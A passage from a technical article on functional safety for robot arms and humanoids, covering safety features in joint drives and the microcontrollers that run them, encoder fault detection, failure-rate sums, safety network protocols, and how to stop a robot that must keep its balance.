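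Torque is harder to measure than speed or position. Motor current gives an estimate, but gearbox friction keeps it from capturing all of the force at the joint. Synapticon's torque limit requires a separate safety-rated torque sensor. The company also says some functions have to run in the robot's safety controller, using data from the drives. These probably include the position and torque limits, because Synapticon's *FSoE* lists neither among the functions that the safety board controls.

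A spring closes a holding brake, and an electric current keeps it open. Safe brake control switches off that current. Synapticon's drives close the brake first and cut the motor's torque after an adjustable delay, so a raised arm does not drop. But this means a motor with faulty control stays powered while the brake closes. Engaging the brake at high speed may also damage it, so the drive should normally slow the joint first.

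A worn brake is hard to tell from a good one until the arm slips. Werner and colleagues recommend regular tests in which the motor pushes against the closed brake with 1.3 times the largest load torque. If the joint moves too far, somebody has to inspect the brake.

### How the microcontroller checks itself

A single wrong bit can disable a microcontroller that enforces these limits. Safety microcontrollers therefore contain circuits that test the rest of the chip while it runs.

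Lockstep cores catch calculation errors caused by radiation or a damaged transistor, but not programming mistakes. Texas Instruments' TMS320F28P65x, a chip that the company recommends for humanoid joints, has lockstep on one of its two main cores, according to Mouser's *Texas Instruments TMS320F28P65x/TMS320F28P65x-Q1 Real-Time MCUs*. The designer can also use reciprocal comparison, in which two cores of different design each calculate the result and software compares the answers. Different designs are less likely to share a hardware fault, but the designer must write the comparison software, and running it takes processing time.

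Error-correcting memory protects stored values from flipped bits. Suppose the elbow's speed limit is 500 milliradians per second and one bit flips in memory. The limit could become 4,596, more than nine times as high, and even a correctly written monitoring program would enforce it. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each value, typically seven for every 32, which let the chip locate and repair any single flipped bit. It can detect two flipped bits but not repair them, and three or more may escape detection. *AVR SD microcontroller*, a description of one of Microchip's safety chips, lists this protection for all of the chip's memories.

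A watchdog detects a program that has stopped, and a windowed watchdog also reacts if the program's signal arrives too early. A program stuck in a loop could still send the signal on time and go undetected. A question-and-answer watchdog makes this less likely by requiring the program to calculate a correct reply each time.

The clock and the supply voltage also need monitors. A clock monitor counts the pulses of one oscillator against those of another, which reveals a clock that runs fast or slow. A voltage supervisor resets the chip or blocks the motor if the supply leaves its permitted range, because a processor with too little voltage may make errors instead of stopping.

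Finally, the chip can test its cores with known inputs, both at startup and between calculations. Staebler and Vanjari of Texas Instruments put the diagnostic coverage of the company's processor self-test at 90%. The designer has to count the remaining 10% as undetected, except for whatever other mechanisms catch.

### Two channels and two encoders

All of these circuits share one piece of silicon, which can overheat or crack. Drives for Category 3 and above therefore usually have two processors. Werner and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each processor reads its own encoder, calculates the joint's speed and position, and has its own way of removing the torque. The processors exchange their results, and either can stop the motor if the joint exceeds a limit or the results disagree.

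According to Staebler and Vanjari, a drive can have two separate safety microcontrollers, one, or none, the same three layouts available for a robot controller. The layout with none takes up the least space, which matters in a robot's wrist.

The engineer has to set a tolerance for differences between the processors' readings. If one encoder sits on the motor shaft and the other on the joint, their readings differ under load because the gearbox between them twists slightly. If the tolerance is too narrow, the arm stops whenever it lifts a heavy bottle, and if it is too wide, the processors take longer to detect a real fault.

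Placing the encoders on different shafts also reveals a slipping gearbox or a loose coupling, whereas two encoders on the same shaft would still agree if the shaft broke. A manufacturer can save space with a single encoder that measures the angle redundantly inside one housing. B&R's *Safety functions* rates the signal from such an encoder at SIL 2. The housing and its coupling need particular care because both measurements depend on them.

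### What happens when an encoder freezes

A frozen encoder keeps reporting its last angle, in the correct format, while the shaft turns. This is dangerous because the reported speed is zero, which satisfies every speed limit.

Suppose the packing arm's elbow is turning at 0.5 radians per second when the coupling of its joint-side encoder comes loose. The control processor times the pulses using the encoder on the motor shaft, but calculates the elbow's position from the joint-side encoder. That encoder's reading now indicates that the elbow has stopped short of its target, so the control processor increases the current and the elbow accelerates at 10 rad/s².

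The safety processors compare the two encoder readings once per millisecond, which is the internal cycle time of Synapticon's safety board, and allow a difference of up to 0.01 radians. The power stage takes 10 milliseconds to switch off, the nominal figure Texas Instruments (2022) gives for its reference design.

| Time after the fault | Event | Actual speed of the elbow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | the joint-side encoder freezes | 0.50 rad/s |
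| 17 ms | the two readings differ by 0.01 radians | 0.67 rad/s |
| 18 ms | the processors detect the difference and trigger safe torque off | 0.68 rad/s |
| 28 ms | the transistors are off and the motor has no torque | 0.78 rad/s |

The elbow has turned about one degree by then. It coasts until friction or the brake stops it, and the drive stays locked until someone deals with the fault. The processors do not need to identify which encoder is wrong, because they respond the same way in either case.

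Most of this depends on the switch-off time. Texas Instruments allows up to 200 milliseconds for the same design. In the worst case, the elbow would accelerate throughout that time, turn 20 degrees and reach 2.7 radians per second.

Braking first would shorten the coasting distance, but the drive would have to brake using a position reading that may be wrong. Manufacturers leave some of this choice to the engineer. Siemens' *Combining encoder types* describes a setting for joints with one encoder that determines whether the drive removes the torque immediately or brakes first.

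The fault is much harder to find at standstill. A healthy encoder on a stationary joint also reports a constant angle, so the two readings agree until the joint moves. With two encoders, the safety processors detect the fault soon after the joint starts moving. With only one, the elbow could sag under its own weight while the encoder reports no movement. *Fundamental safety instructions* (2016), part of a Siemens drive manual, warns of this for suspended loads. It recommends two encoders on separate shafts, or a documented analysis showing that the mechanical fault cannot occur. For electrical faults, an encoder with analogue signals also helps, because a dead circuit is unlikely to produce a valid pair of voltages.

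Some drives rely on regular movement to expose such faults. *Safety engineering*, a manual for a Lenze safety module, requires the motor to exceed the comparison tolerance for more than two seconds during operation. A packing arm does this all day, but a joint that holds a load in one position for a whole shift might not.

### A single-channel design for PL d

Two channels in every joint take up space and add cost, and PL d does not always require them. *Simplifying Robotics Motor Drive Safety Assessments* (Vicario and Mogensen) describes a Category 2 drive from Texas Instruments, using a mobile robot's wheel motor as the example. One microcontroller controls the motor and runs the safety functions. An external question-and-answer watchdog and an external voltage supervisor monitor the microcontroller, and a separate safe-stop signal can disable the motor.

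The watchdog is in the chip that powers the microcontroller, while the voltage supervisor is a separate chip. ISO 13849 assumes that a single fault can disable a whole chip. If the power chip supervised its own voltage, one fault could both cause a wrong voltage and disable the alarm.

Because there is no second channel, the tests have to detect a fault before it can hurt anybody. Vicario and Mogensen use the speeds and distances in ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, to estimate that the drive has 415 milliseconds to reach the safe state after a fault. They reserve at most a tenth of that, 41.5 milliseconds, for a complete round of tests.

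They are inconsistent about how many faults the tests must find. The text asks for a safe failure fraction of 60% in the microcontroller, but the summary table asks for 90%. The fraction is

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU),

where λ_S is the rate of harmless failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and λ_DU the rate of those they miss. If half of all failures are harmless, a fraction of 60% means detecting only a fifth of the dangerous ones, while 90% means detecting four fifths. The higher figure is the right one, because IEC 61508 requires 90% for a complex chip without redundancy at SIL 2.

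The time budget would be too long for the packing arm, because a joint accelerating from rest at 10 rad/s² turns 49 degrees in 415 milliseconds. The drive also has only one position sensor, so it cannot detect a frozen sensor by comparing two readings. In its own guidance on humanoids, Texas Instruments says that ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires Category 3, whereas the truck standard leaves the structure open. The company advises humanoid designers to plan for at least Category 3 and PL d. The single-channel drive is therefore a reasonable choice for wheels but a doubtful one for arms and legs.

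### Established collaborative arms

Collaborative arms from Universal Robots, Franka and KUKA already have drives, encoders and brakes inside their joints, and a central safety controller that combines the joint data. They differ mainly in how they measure force. Franka's arms and KUKA's LBR iiwa have a torque sensor on the output side of the gearbox in each of their seven joints, so they can detect a light touch. Universal Robots' arms estimate joint torque from the motor current, which is less precise but doesn't require torque sensors in the joints.

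On all of these arms, some limits apply to single joints and others, such as the limit on tool speed, apply to the whole arm. Universal Robots also lets the user limit the arm's stopping time and stopping distance. The arm then slows down whenever it is moving too fast to stop within those limits, much like a supervisor that keeps a robot inside its recoverable set.

### Certified parts, functions and robots

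Manufacturers use "SIL 3" for chips, designs and finished drives alike, but the label means something different in each case.

A microcontroller's safety rating, like that of NVIDIA's safety island, describes what a designer could build with the part. Texas Instruments' *Functional Safety Manual for TMS320F28P65x Real-Time Microcontrollers* reports a systematic capability of SIL 3, meaning the development process was strict enough for that level. The hardware reaches only SIL 2, and it needs a suitable safety concept around it, such as reciprocal comparison, to do so. Texas Instruments developed the chip without a particular machine in mind and leaves the system designer to determine the safety level of the finished system.

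An approved concept is a step closer to certification but is still not a certified function. In *Technical Report on the Concept of the Safety Component Safe Torque Off* (Valente, 2022), the testing organisation TÜV SÜD found Texas Instruments' reference design "capable to support" SIL 3 and PL e. TÜV SÜD did not review the self-tests, the microcontroller that runs them or the project management. Whoever builds the drive has to supply all of these and have the diagnostics assessed again. Texas Instruments set a target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour but did not calculate the rate in the concept study.

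Certification of a drive function covers the finished hardware and software. According to Synapticon's *ACTILINK-JD featuring POSITRON Safety AI*, the company's joint modules for humanoids have safe torque off and safe brake control certified to SIL 3 and PL e. A robot builder can use these functions without analysing every component, but something still has to trigger them. SEW-Eurodrive's *Functional safety technology* forbids using the company's drive for any safety function without a higher-level safety system.

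Certifying a robot requires assessing each complete safety function, from the sensor to the last joint, and adding the failure rates of its parts. If each joint fails to remove its torque at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, an arm with six joints has a combined rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still within PL e. A humanoid can have up to 70 joints, which gives a combined rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and puts it in PL d, even without counting the sensors and the safety controller.

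Werner and colleagues describe the same problem in machines where as many as 20 movements could injure one person. ISO 13849 now lets designers assess the hazard from each moving part separately, which avoids much of the addition. A humanoid's designer would have to justify treating the joints separately, because a fault in the shoulder, elbow or wrist may make the hand strike someone.

The robot assessment also has to establish that a joint without torque is safe. Werner and colleagues assume this in all their example circuits, and it is true of the packing arm once its brakes have closed. Synapticon calls removing torque dangerous for a humanoid that has to balance, and offers an alternative that uses the motors to slow the fall.

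## How the two approaches compare and how robots combine them

A joint drive monitors one shaft and can react within milliseconds. A supervision layer works with older data, but it has readings from every joint and often information about people. How much each can do alone depends on the hazard.

### Holding down the speed of the tip

For example, an arm might have two links, each 0.4 metres long, and a limit of 1 radian per second on both joints. When the arm is stretched out, the shoulder can move the tip at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 metres per second, and the elbow can add 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The tip can therefore move at 1.2 metres per second while both joints stay within their limits.

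DGUV's *Industrial robots* gives 0.25 metres per second as the reduced speed for setting up and programming a robot, measured at the tool holder. Neither drive can measure that speed. If the arm has only joint limits, they have to cover the worst pose with both joints turning the same way:

0.8ω + 0.4ω ≤ 0.25, so ω ≤ 0.208 rad/s.

A supervisor that tracks the whole pose can allow much faster motion. If the shoulder is still, the tip moves around the elbow in a circle of radius 0.4 metres, so the elbow can turn at 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 radians per second. A quarter turn then takes 2.5 seconds instead of 7.5. Relying on joint limits slows the arm more as joints are added. A third link of the same length would reduce the limit to about 0.10 radians per second for every joint.

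The supervisor has to check the speed of other points on the arm as well as the tip. If the arm is stretched out and the shoulder turns at 0.7 radians per second while the elbow turns the opposite way at 1 radian per second, the tip moves at only 0.16 metres per second, but the elbow moves at 0.28 metres per second and could hit somebody.

Industrial robot controllers already offer both kinds of limit. *Safety Functions and Safety Integrity*, part of a robot controller's manual, lists tip speed and the speed of each axis as separate safety functions at PL d.

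### Reaction time

*Inside the Distributed Brain*, by O'Sullivan, Johnson and Naughton of the chipmaker Analog Devices, divides a humanoid's control into three layers by time scale. Joint reflexes take less than 5 milliseconds, whole-body coordination takes 5 to 20, and a learned controller takes 50 or more. The paper places some safety enforcement in each of the two faster layers.

Suppose a fault makes an elbow accelerate at 10 rad/s², as in the example of the frozen encoder. The drive checks its limits every millisecond and needs 10 milliseconds to switch off the torque. If the supervisor checks the limits instead, the elbow's speed has to reach it over the network and the stop command has to travel back. Synapticon gives 6 milliseconds as the shortest cycle for safety messages to its drives. For this case, the table includes 6 milliseconds in each direction and 5 milliseconds for the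 supervisor's program.

| Where the limit is checked | Time until the torque is off | Speed gained by the elbow |
|---|---|---|
| in the drive | 11 ms | 0.11 rad/s |
| in the supervisor | 28 ms | 0.28 rad/s |
| in the supervisor, link fails, 15 ms watchdog | 37 ms | 0.37 rad/s |
| in the supervisor, link fails, 150 ms watchdog | 172 ms | 1.72 rad/s |

The last two rows follow the method in PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016). The designer adds up the longest normal delay of every part, then assumes that one part fails at the worst moment and adds the difference between that part's watchdog time and its longest normal delay.

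The watchdog setting can therefore matter more than where the logic runs. Synapticon says 15 milliseconds or more is typical for its drives. SEW-Eurodrive's *Entering safety parameters* recommends a watchdog time of at least three times the safety program's cycle, typically 150 milliseconds or more. That program should not run more often than once every 50 milliseconds, so the real total on such a system would be longer than in the table.

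The drive is faster only for faults it can detect itself. When a hand enters the crate at the packing bench, the joint drives cannot react until the supervisor sends them a message.

### Single points of failure

If a supervisor's hardware fails, its second channel should still stop the robot. The whole robot then stands idle until somebody repairs the supervisor. A failed safety microcontroller in a joint directly affects only that joint, but this may not be better. If the elbow goes limp while the shoulder keeps driving, the arm can swing unpredictably, so something still has to stop the shoulder.

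More safety devices also mean more false stops. If each of a robot's thirty drives had one false stop every ten years of operation, the robot would stop about every four months.

### Adding up thirty drives

Failure rates add up in the same way. Suppose a safety function needs thirty drives to remove their torque, and each has a PFHD of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. One such drive would qualify for PL e, but twenty together reach the PL e limit. All thirty have a combined rate of 30 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the band for PL d even before the designer adds the failure rates of the sensor and the supervisor.

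ISO 13849 allows moving parts to be assessed separately when their hazards overlap, meaning that they can injure the same person at the same place. This may reduce the sum. In *One big dilemma of the probabilistic approach of the standards ISO 13849-1*, Schaefer, Hauke and colleagues (2010) accepted that the full sum is mathematically correct, but proposed giving each hazard its own safety function because large machines could otherwise miss the required level with any available technology.

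DGUV's *Safety functions to EN ISO 13849-1 where multiple overlapping hazards are present* (2010) applies the proposal to a cell in which an operator stands within reach of three robots. If each robot had six drives like those in the illustration, the sum for all the drives would be 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With a separate safety function for each robot, the sum for each function would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The operator's risk is the same either way, and the lecture acknowledges that an injured person does not care which drive was responsible. It defends the split on the practical grounds that the older standard, EN 954-1, never required such sums, and machines built to it did not have unusually many accidents.

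The split helps little with a humanoid, because Schaefer and colleagues count all the movements of one multi-axis robot together. A designer could argue that the left and right arms are separate machine parts, but the legs and waist move both. If twelve of the thirty drives are in the legs, three in the waist, seven in each arm and one in the neck, a fault in any of 22 drives could move the left hand. At 5 × 10⁻⁹ per drive, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is still PL d.

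DGUV also mentions using a Markov model when the sum is only slightly too high. This may give a lower figure because the standard's simplified method is always conservative. The model takes much more work and does not help a machine that is far over the limit.

The drop to PL d is not a problem for many robots, because the industrial robot standard has long required that level. The designer still needs each drive's actual failure rate, not just its grade. Thirty drives that each have a PFHD of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is also PL e, add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c. Real figures for whole arms can be higher than the one in the illustration. For example, Doosan gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the functions that limit the momentum and mechanical power of its A0509 arm, which puts them in PL d.

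A central power switch avoids adding a failure rate for each joint, because its own rate stays the same however many motors draw power through it. But it can only cut power to all the motors at once, whereas drives can stop one joint while another holds its position.

### Sending safety messages over an ordinary network

A supervisor that controls joint drives needs a reliable way to reach them. In older machines, each safety signal had its own wires. Newer ones send safety messages over the same network as ordinary motion commands. Two common protocols for this are Fail Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE), which Digit uses, and PROFIsafe.

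Both treat the network as a "black channel", meaning the designer assumes nothing about its reliability. The devices at each end have to detect every error themselves, using four measures.

| Measure | How it works | Errors it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | each message has the next number in a series | repeated, missing or reordered messages |
| Checksum | the sender calculates a number from the content, and the receiver repeats the calculation | altered bits |
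| Connection identifier | each pair of devices has its own code | messages from or to the wrong device |
| Watchdog | a timer restarts with every valid new message | late or missing messages |

In PROFIsafe, the two devices generate the same pseudorandom series of sequence numbers and include the current number when they calculate the checksum, so the number itself is never sent over the network. If a faulty network switch resends an old "no danger" message, its content is intact, but its checksum doesn't match the current number and the receiver rejects it. The checksum has 32 bits, so about one in 4.3 billion randomly garbled messages would pass.

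EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019) describes a protocol in which a safety controller and a drive take turns sending messages. The controller sends a message and starts a watchdog timer. The drive checks the message and replies with its own data, and the controller sends its next message only after receiving a valid reply. The drive also runs a watchdog timer, so each side can detect when the other stops responding.

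Both protocols keep the rate of dangerous transmission errors below 10⁻⁹ per hour on each connection, even if the network corrupts one bit in a hundred. That limit is 1% of the highest rate allowed for SIL 3. A function that depends on thirty drives has thirty connections, so their errors could add up to 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and raise the total in the illustration from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

With such a protocol, the safety controller no longer needs separate cables to the drives. Even the robot's main computer, which runs the learned controller, can pass the messages along. ICube Robotics' *FSoE (Fail-Safe over EtherCAT)*, a tutorial for robot developers, explains that the main computer needs no certification because it only copies safety messages between devices. If it crashes or scrambles a message, the drives detect the error and stop.

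This protection has two limits. Neither protocol can correct wrong data from a device, so a false angle from a drive's faulty encoder can arrive intact. The checksums also guard against accidents rather than attacks, because anyone who knows the published format can calculate a valid checksum, as can software on the main computer. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International therefore requires operators to keep PROFIsafe networks inside protected zones. A robot builder who routes safety messages through the learned controller's computer should also prevent the controller's software from writing to them, or the no-bypass rule no longer holds.

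### What the drives do when messages stop

Suppose a cable breaks inside the shoulder of the packing arm. The elbow and wrist drives stop receiving messages, and their watchdogs run out after 15 milliseconds. Synapticon's drives then trigger safe torque off. The safety controller gets no replies from these drives, so its own watchdogs run out too. Its program can then stop the shoulder, which is still connected.

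Repairing the cable is not enough to restart the arm. An FSoE connection resets after an error, and the devices must then identify each other, open a new session and check their safety parameters before a drive may leave its safe state. PROFIsafe can also require an operator to acknowledge the fault.

A short watchdog time makes the robot safer only if the network delivers messages within that time. Ding and colleagues measured delays of 30 to 39 milliseconds on a wireless link, where a 15-millisecond watchdog would stop the robot constantly. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that frequent false stops may tempt staff to tamper with or remove a safety function.

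Removing torque suits the packing arm, but not a machine that needs power to stay safe. Digit, for example, fell after losing contact with its external controller. Under PROFIsafe, a device that loses contact normally replaces all its inputs with zeros, which means "switch off". A device with a different safe state, such as a fan that ventilates a burner, can use a separate flag to activate that state. The protocol only carries the flag, so the builder of a two-legged robot still has to design its safe state.

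### Wiring, cost and changes

Hard-wiring a two-channel safe torque off takes at least two signal wires per joint, or sixty for a robot with thirty joints. Many of these wires would pass through the moving waist and shoulders, and they could carry only on/off signals. A network cable also carries back each joint's position and speed.

The extra traffic is modest. If each of thirty joints sends eight bytes of position, speed and status, checksums and identifiers increase each message to 19 bytes. The shortest command to a joint is 6 bytes. One exchange with every joint takes 750 bytes, and repeating it every 6 milliseconds takes 1 megabit per second. Texas Instruments puts the typical minimum for a humanoid's network at about 8 megabits per second, so safety messages would use about an eighth of that.

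The joints usually still need safety hardware when the safety logic is in a supervisor. The supervisor can calculate a reliable tip speed only if every joint sends it a reliable angle, which usually takes redundant sensing and a safety processor in each joint. A builder who leaves these out needs another certified measurement of the arm's motion.

The two approaches differ more in the work that follows a change.

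| Change | Limits stored in the joints | Limits in the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | no new safety work if the drives don't rely on it | no new safety work if the supervisor doesn't rely on it |
| Lower permitted tip speed | recalculate the joint limits, enter them in every drive and test each joint | change one value and test the tip speed |
| Longer gripper | recalculate and test the joint limits, because the arm reaches further | enter the new length and test the tip speed |
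| Different type of drive | new PFHD sum and stopping distances | new PFHD sum and stopping distances |
| New sensor for detecting people | no effect without a supervisor | new logic, followed by tests of every function that uses the sensor |

Replacing a broken drive with an identical one is easier. PROFIsafe systems can store each drive's safety parameters centrally and load them into the replacement. The new drive calculates a signature from the parameters and compares it with the signature in the approved configuration to detect a wrong or outdated file. This is useful with thirty drives, because someone entering the limits by hand would eventually make a mistake.

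### The case for distributed safety and the case for central safety

Most of the published arguments come from companies that sell one of the approaches. In Control Engineering's *Integrated and distributed safety for motion control*, Chris Woller of Beckhoff, which makes industrial controllers and drives, argues that central safety logic requires a large program that is hard to understand and modify. He says logic spread across drives and input modules comes in small pieces that are easier to maintain.

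That argument is convincing for functions that belong to one device. Woller gives the example of a robot that switches between a milling tool and a cutting tool, each with its own safety logic. The argument is less convincing for tip speed, because no small piece of logic in one joint can enforce it, and an engineer who modifies one joint's limit has to consider all the others. In discussing drives for robot joints, exida, which certifies safety equipment, likewise says that analysing a joint individually is not sufficient because it is so tightly integrated into the arm.

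In the same article, Andy Sklierenko of the motor manufacturer Moons' argues that distributed safety is faster because the central controller may be busy with other systems when a person breaks a light curtain. He says the robot should therefore interpret the situation and respond by itself. But this supports giving each robot its own safety controller and sensors, since a drive in the elbow can't interpret a light curtain.

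Sklierenko's stronger argument is that if every axis has safe torque off, the builder only has to certify the circuit that removes the torque, not all the software that would otherwise stop the motor and keep it at rest. This holds at least for machines that are safe without torque.

The main argument for central safety is coordination. NexCobot, which sells robot controllers, uses one controller for motion and another for safety. According to Control Design's *How to expand the fieldbus and enable functional safety of a robot* (2025), this arrangement can coordinate 35 to 50 joints and stop them quickly. The servo drives have FSoE built in, so this central design also relies on safety functions in the joints.

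Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which supplies safety equipment for mobile robots, wants the central layer to take more context into account. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Bivans argues that most safety layers have too little information about the robot, its surroundings and its goals, so they have to be designed for the worst case and restrict a lot of harmless behaviour. Bivans proposes a middle layer that assesses the context and chooses a proportionate response, such as slowing down or taking another route, so that the robot rarely needs an emergency stop.

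For the two-link arm, knowing the pose tripled the elbow's permitted speed, which supports part of this argument. But a pose is easy to measure, while a layer that predicts what people nearby are about to do would probably need a neural network, which would be hard to certify if its predictions could relax a limit.

None of these companies reports testing both approaches on the same robot. The calculations above suggest that joint microcontrollers are better for fast internal faults and the supervisor is better for anything that involves several joints or a person, which is why most designs use both.

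### The supervisor decides and the joints enforce

In the usual hybrid, the safety controller collects certified positions and speeds from the drives, combines them with data from the sensors that detect people, and chooses limits for the current situation. The drives enforce these limits locally.

This can work well on the two-link arm. When somebody comes near, the supervisor orders the shoulder to hold its position and the elbow to stay below 0.6 radians per second. The tip can then move at no more than 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 metres per second in any pose. Each drive checks only its own shaft and doesn't need the tip's position. If the elbow exceeds its limit, it loses torque within about 11 milliseconds.

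This doesn't work for every limit. When both joints have to move at once, the supervisor must either give them low limits or monitor the tip speed itself. Synapticon lists a cycle time of 7 milliseconds for messages between the drives and the safety controller. In that time, the tip of the example arm could move about 8 millimetres at its top speed of 1.2 metres per second, so the supervisor has to add a small margin to every distance it calculates.

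Synapticon sells both parts of such a hybrid, the safety controller and the drives. The controller, the STA1, has two 800-megahertz processors, 24 two-channel safety inputs and 16 two-channel outputs, and it communicates with the drives over FSoE. According to Synapticon's *POSITRON SAFETY AI*, typical safety controllers monitor fewer than ten joints and can calculate the pose of at most six. The company's own software covers more than thirty joints, and its architecture allows for more than fifty. In Synapticon's *Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots*, the individual drives monitor speed and torque limits.

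Monitoring thirty joints takes little computation. Each joint contributes a four-by-four matrix that describes how it moves the next link. Multiplying thirty of these takes about 2,000 multiplications, which an 800-megahertz processor can do in well under a millisecond. It is harder to obtain thirty angles that are all certified and recent, because one wrong angle in the hip shifts the calculated position of both hands. Joint angles also show only where the robot's parts are relative to each other, so a walking robot needs other measurements, such as its tilt, to locate a hand relative to the floor or a person.

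Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a project for an unnamed humanoid manufacturer that had already finished its robot and chosen its actuators. Synapticon adapted the STA1 to this robot, used it to monitor up to thirty axes, and linked it to a system that detects people. In a dangerous situation, the safety controller coordinates the drives, which brake the joints with a controlled countertorque instead of letting them go limp. The company does not report reaction times or a PFHD for the finished robot.

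TÜV Rheinland certified the STA1's hardware to SIL 3 and PL e, but a robot that uses it still needs its own assessment. In *POSITRON Safety AI x NVIDIA Halos* (2026), Synapticon's chief executive, Simon Fischinger, says the same of safety chips, though the company also sells certification services.

Synapticon adds two further layers, one that detects people and one that judges situations. The first analyses the camera images with two different methods, for example one with a neural network and one without. The robot may relax a protective measure only if neither method detects a person. The second uses large neural networks to recognise dangerous tasks, such as cutting with a knife while somebody approaches, and tightens the limits in response. As long as it can only tighten them, its mistakes cannot weaken the robot's protection.

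In a hybrid, the supervisor should also intervene before a drive reaches its own limit, because the drive's response is usually much harsher. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a real robot whose learned controller, outside the conditions of its training, drove a joint past its limit and triggered a hardware shutdown. With a barrier-function filter between the controller and the motors, the joint stayed within its range and the shutdown never triggered. The filter has no safety grade, but it doesn't need one for this purpose because the hardware limit still applies if the filter fails.

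## Stopping a robot that must balance

When a safety controller removes torque from the packing arm, the arm becomes harmless as soon as its brakes close. The same command makes a walking humanoid fall over. Ding and colleagues call this difference the fail-passive gap. Machinery standards are written for machines that are safe without power, but a balancing robot is safe only while its balance controller works, and that controller is often a neural network.

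### Why cutting the power makes it fall

Friction helps hold up an industrial arm even without brakes. Sim and Ramos (2021), in *The dynamic effect of mechanical losses of transmissions*, explain that such arms do not collapse when switched off because their joints resist movement. The same friction would make a legged robot clumsy, since its legs have to give way quickly when a foot lands. Designers therefore keep friction low, so the knees fold when the motors lose torque.

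Brakes in every joint would stop the knees from folding, but the robot could still tip over with its joints locked. Designers generally have to assume a locked pose is unstable, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of an IEEE study group (Prather and Keller, 2025).

The report gives the average humanoid as 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. If such a robot toppled like a rigid, uniform rod pivoting at the feet, its head would hit the floor at √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63), or about 6.9 metres per second. The fall would release about 530 joules, roughly 2,000 times the 0.265 joules that Römer and colleagues allowed for an impact with a hand. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds. A robot whose knees folded would land less violently, but it could still trap a person underneath.

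The robot therefore has to keep its power on and come to a balanced standstill, which it cannot always do at once. In the simplest model of walking, a robot whose centre of mass is at height h and moving at speed v can stop in one step only if it puts its foot on the capture point, which is v√(h/g) ahead of that centre. For a height of 0.8 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, that distance is 29 centimetres. If the stop command arrives while a foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first, because freezing its joints would leave the foot in the wrong place.

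Braking harder can also cause a fall, because a sudden halt may disturb the robot more than its balance controller can correct. Engineers therefore have to find the quickest stop that won't make the robot fall, a problem that Ding and colleagues say has no counterpart in the standards for ordinary machines.

Even when standing still, the robot can fall because of a software error, a lost sensor signal or a hard push. Hardware failure rates cover only some of these causes. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because whether a robot falls depends on what it is doing and on its surroundings, and it can fall with every component working. They propose measuring how often a robot succeeds at defined tasks, but in September 2025 no standard test for balance existed. ISO is drafting a safety standard for balancing robots.

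Manufacturers have been slow to provide any dependable stop. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics says that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red stop button.

### The Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety system around a humanoid to find out which part they could not grade. Their robot, a Unitree G1, carries a one-inch cube between two workstations along a conveyor. The conveyor closes off most of the edge of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side.

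When a person or the robot breaks the light curtain, or someone presses the emergency stop, a fail-safe PLC sends a stop command over an industrial wireless network using PROFIsafe. A second PLC, a program running on the robot's own computer, receives the command and tells the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot stays there until an operator clears the cause and acknowledges the stop. If the messages stop arriving, a watchdog triggers the same response.

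The robot also has a laser-based obstacle stop. Ding and colleagues leave it out of the safety argument because they have not established its reliability or independence.

For comparison, they use the worked example of an emergency stop for an ordinary machine. The table lists the example's three parts beside those of the humanoid cell.

| Part | Ordinary machine | PFHD under ISO 13849 | PFHD under IEC 62061 | Humanoid cell |
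|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | emergency stop button and wiring | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | light curtain, button and input module |
| Evaluation | fail-safe PLC with its modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | fail-safe PLC |
| Reaction | two contactors cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | wireless link, software PLC and walking controller |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ | no figure |

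These numbers are for the ordinary machine, so the humanoid cell would need its own calculation. That calculation is routine for detection and evaluation, because the light curtain, the button and the PLC are industrial safety products with known failure data.

The reaction is harder to certify because a biped would fall if contactors cut its power. Two contactors are among the easiest parts of a machine to certify, since engineers know how often they fail and can monitor whether they have opened. The cell instead uses a software PLC on a computer with no safety rating, and Unitree's proprietary walking controller. Nobody has a failure rate for either, so the whole safety function has no PFHD, however good the safety PLC and the light curtain are.

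If the software PLC ran on a safety-rated computer, the robot would receive the stop command reliably, but it would still depend on the walking controller to carry it out.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the robot's response to a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems closer, because the robot stays powered while it stands.

### How far away people must be

Ding and colleagues also broke the response time down into stages.

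| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | configured |
| PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms | measured |
| Wireless link carries the command | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms | measured and configured |
| Robot's computer processes it | 5–20 ms | measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | measured on video |

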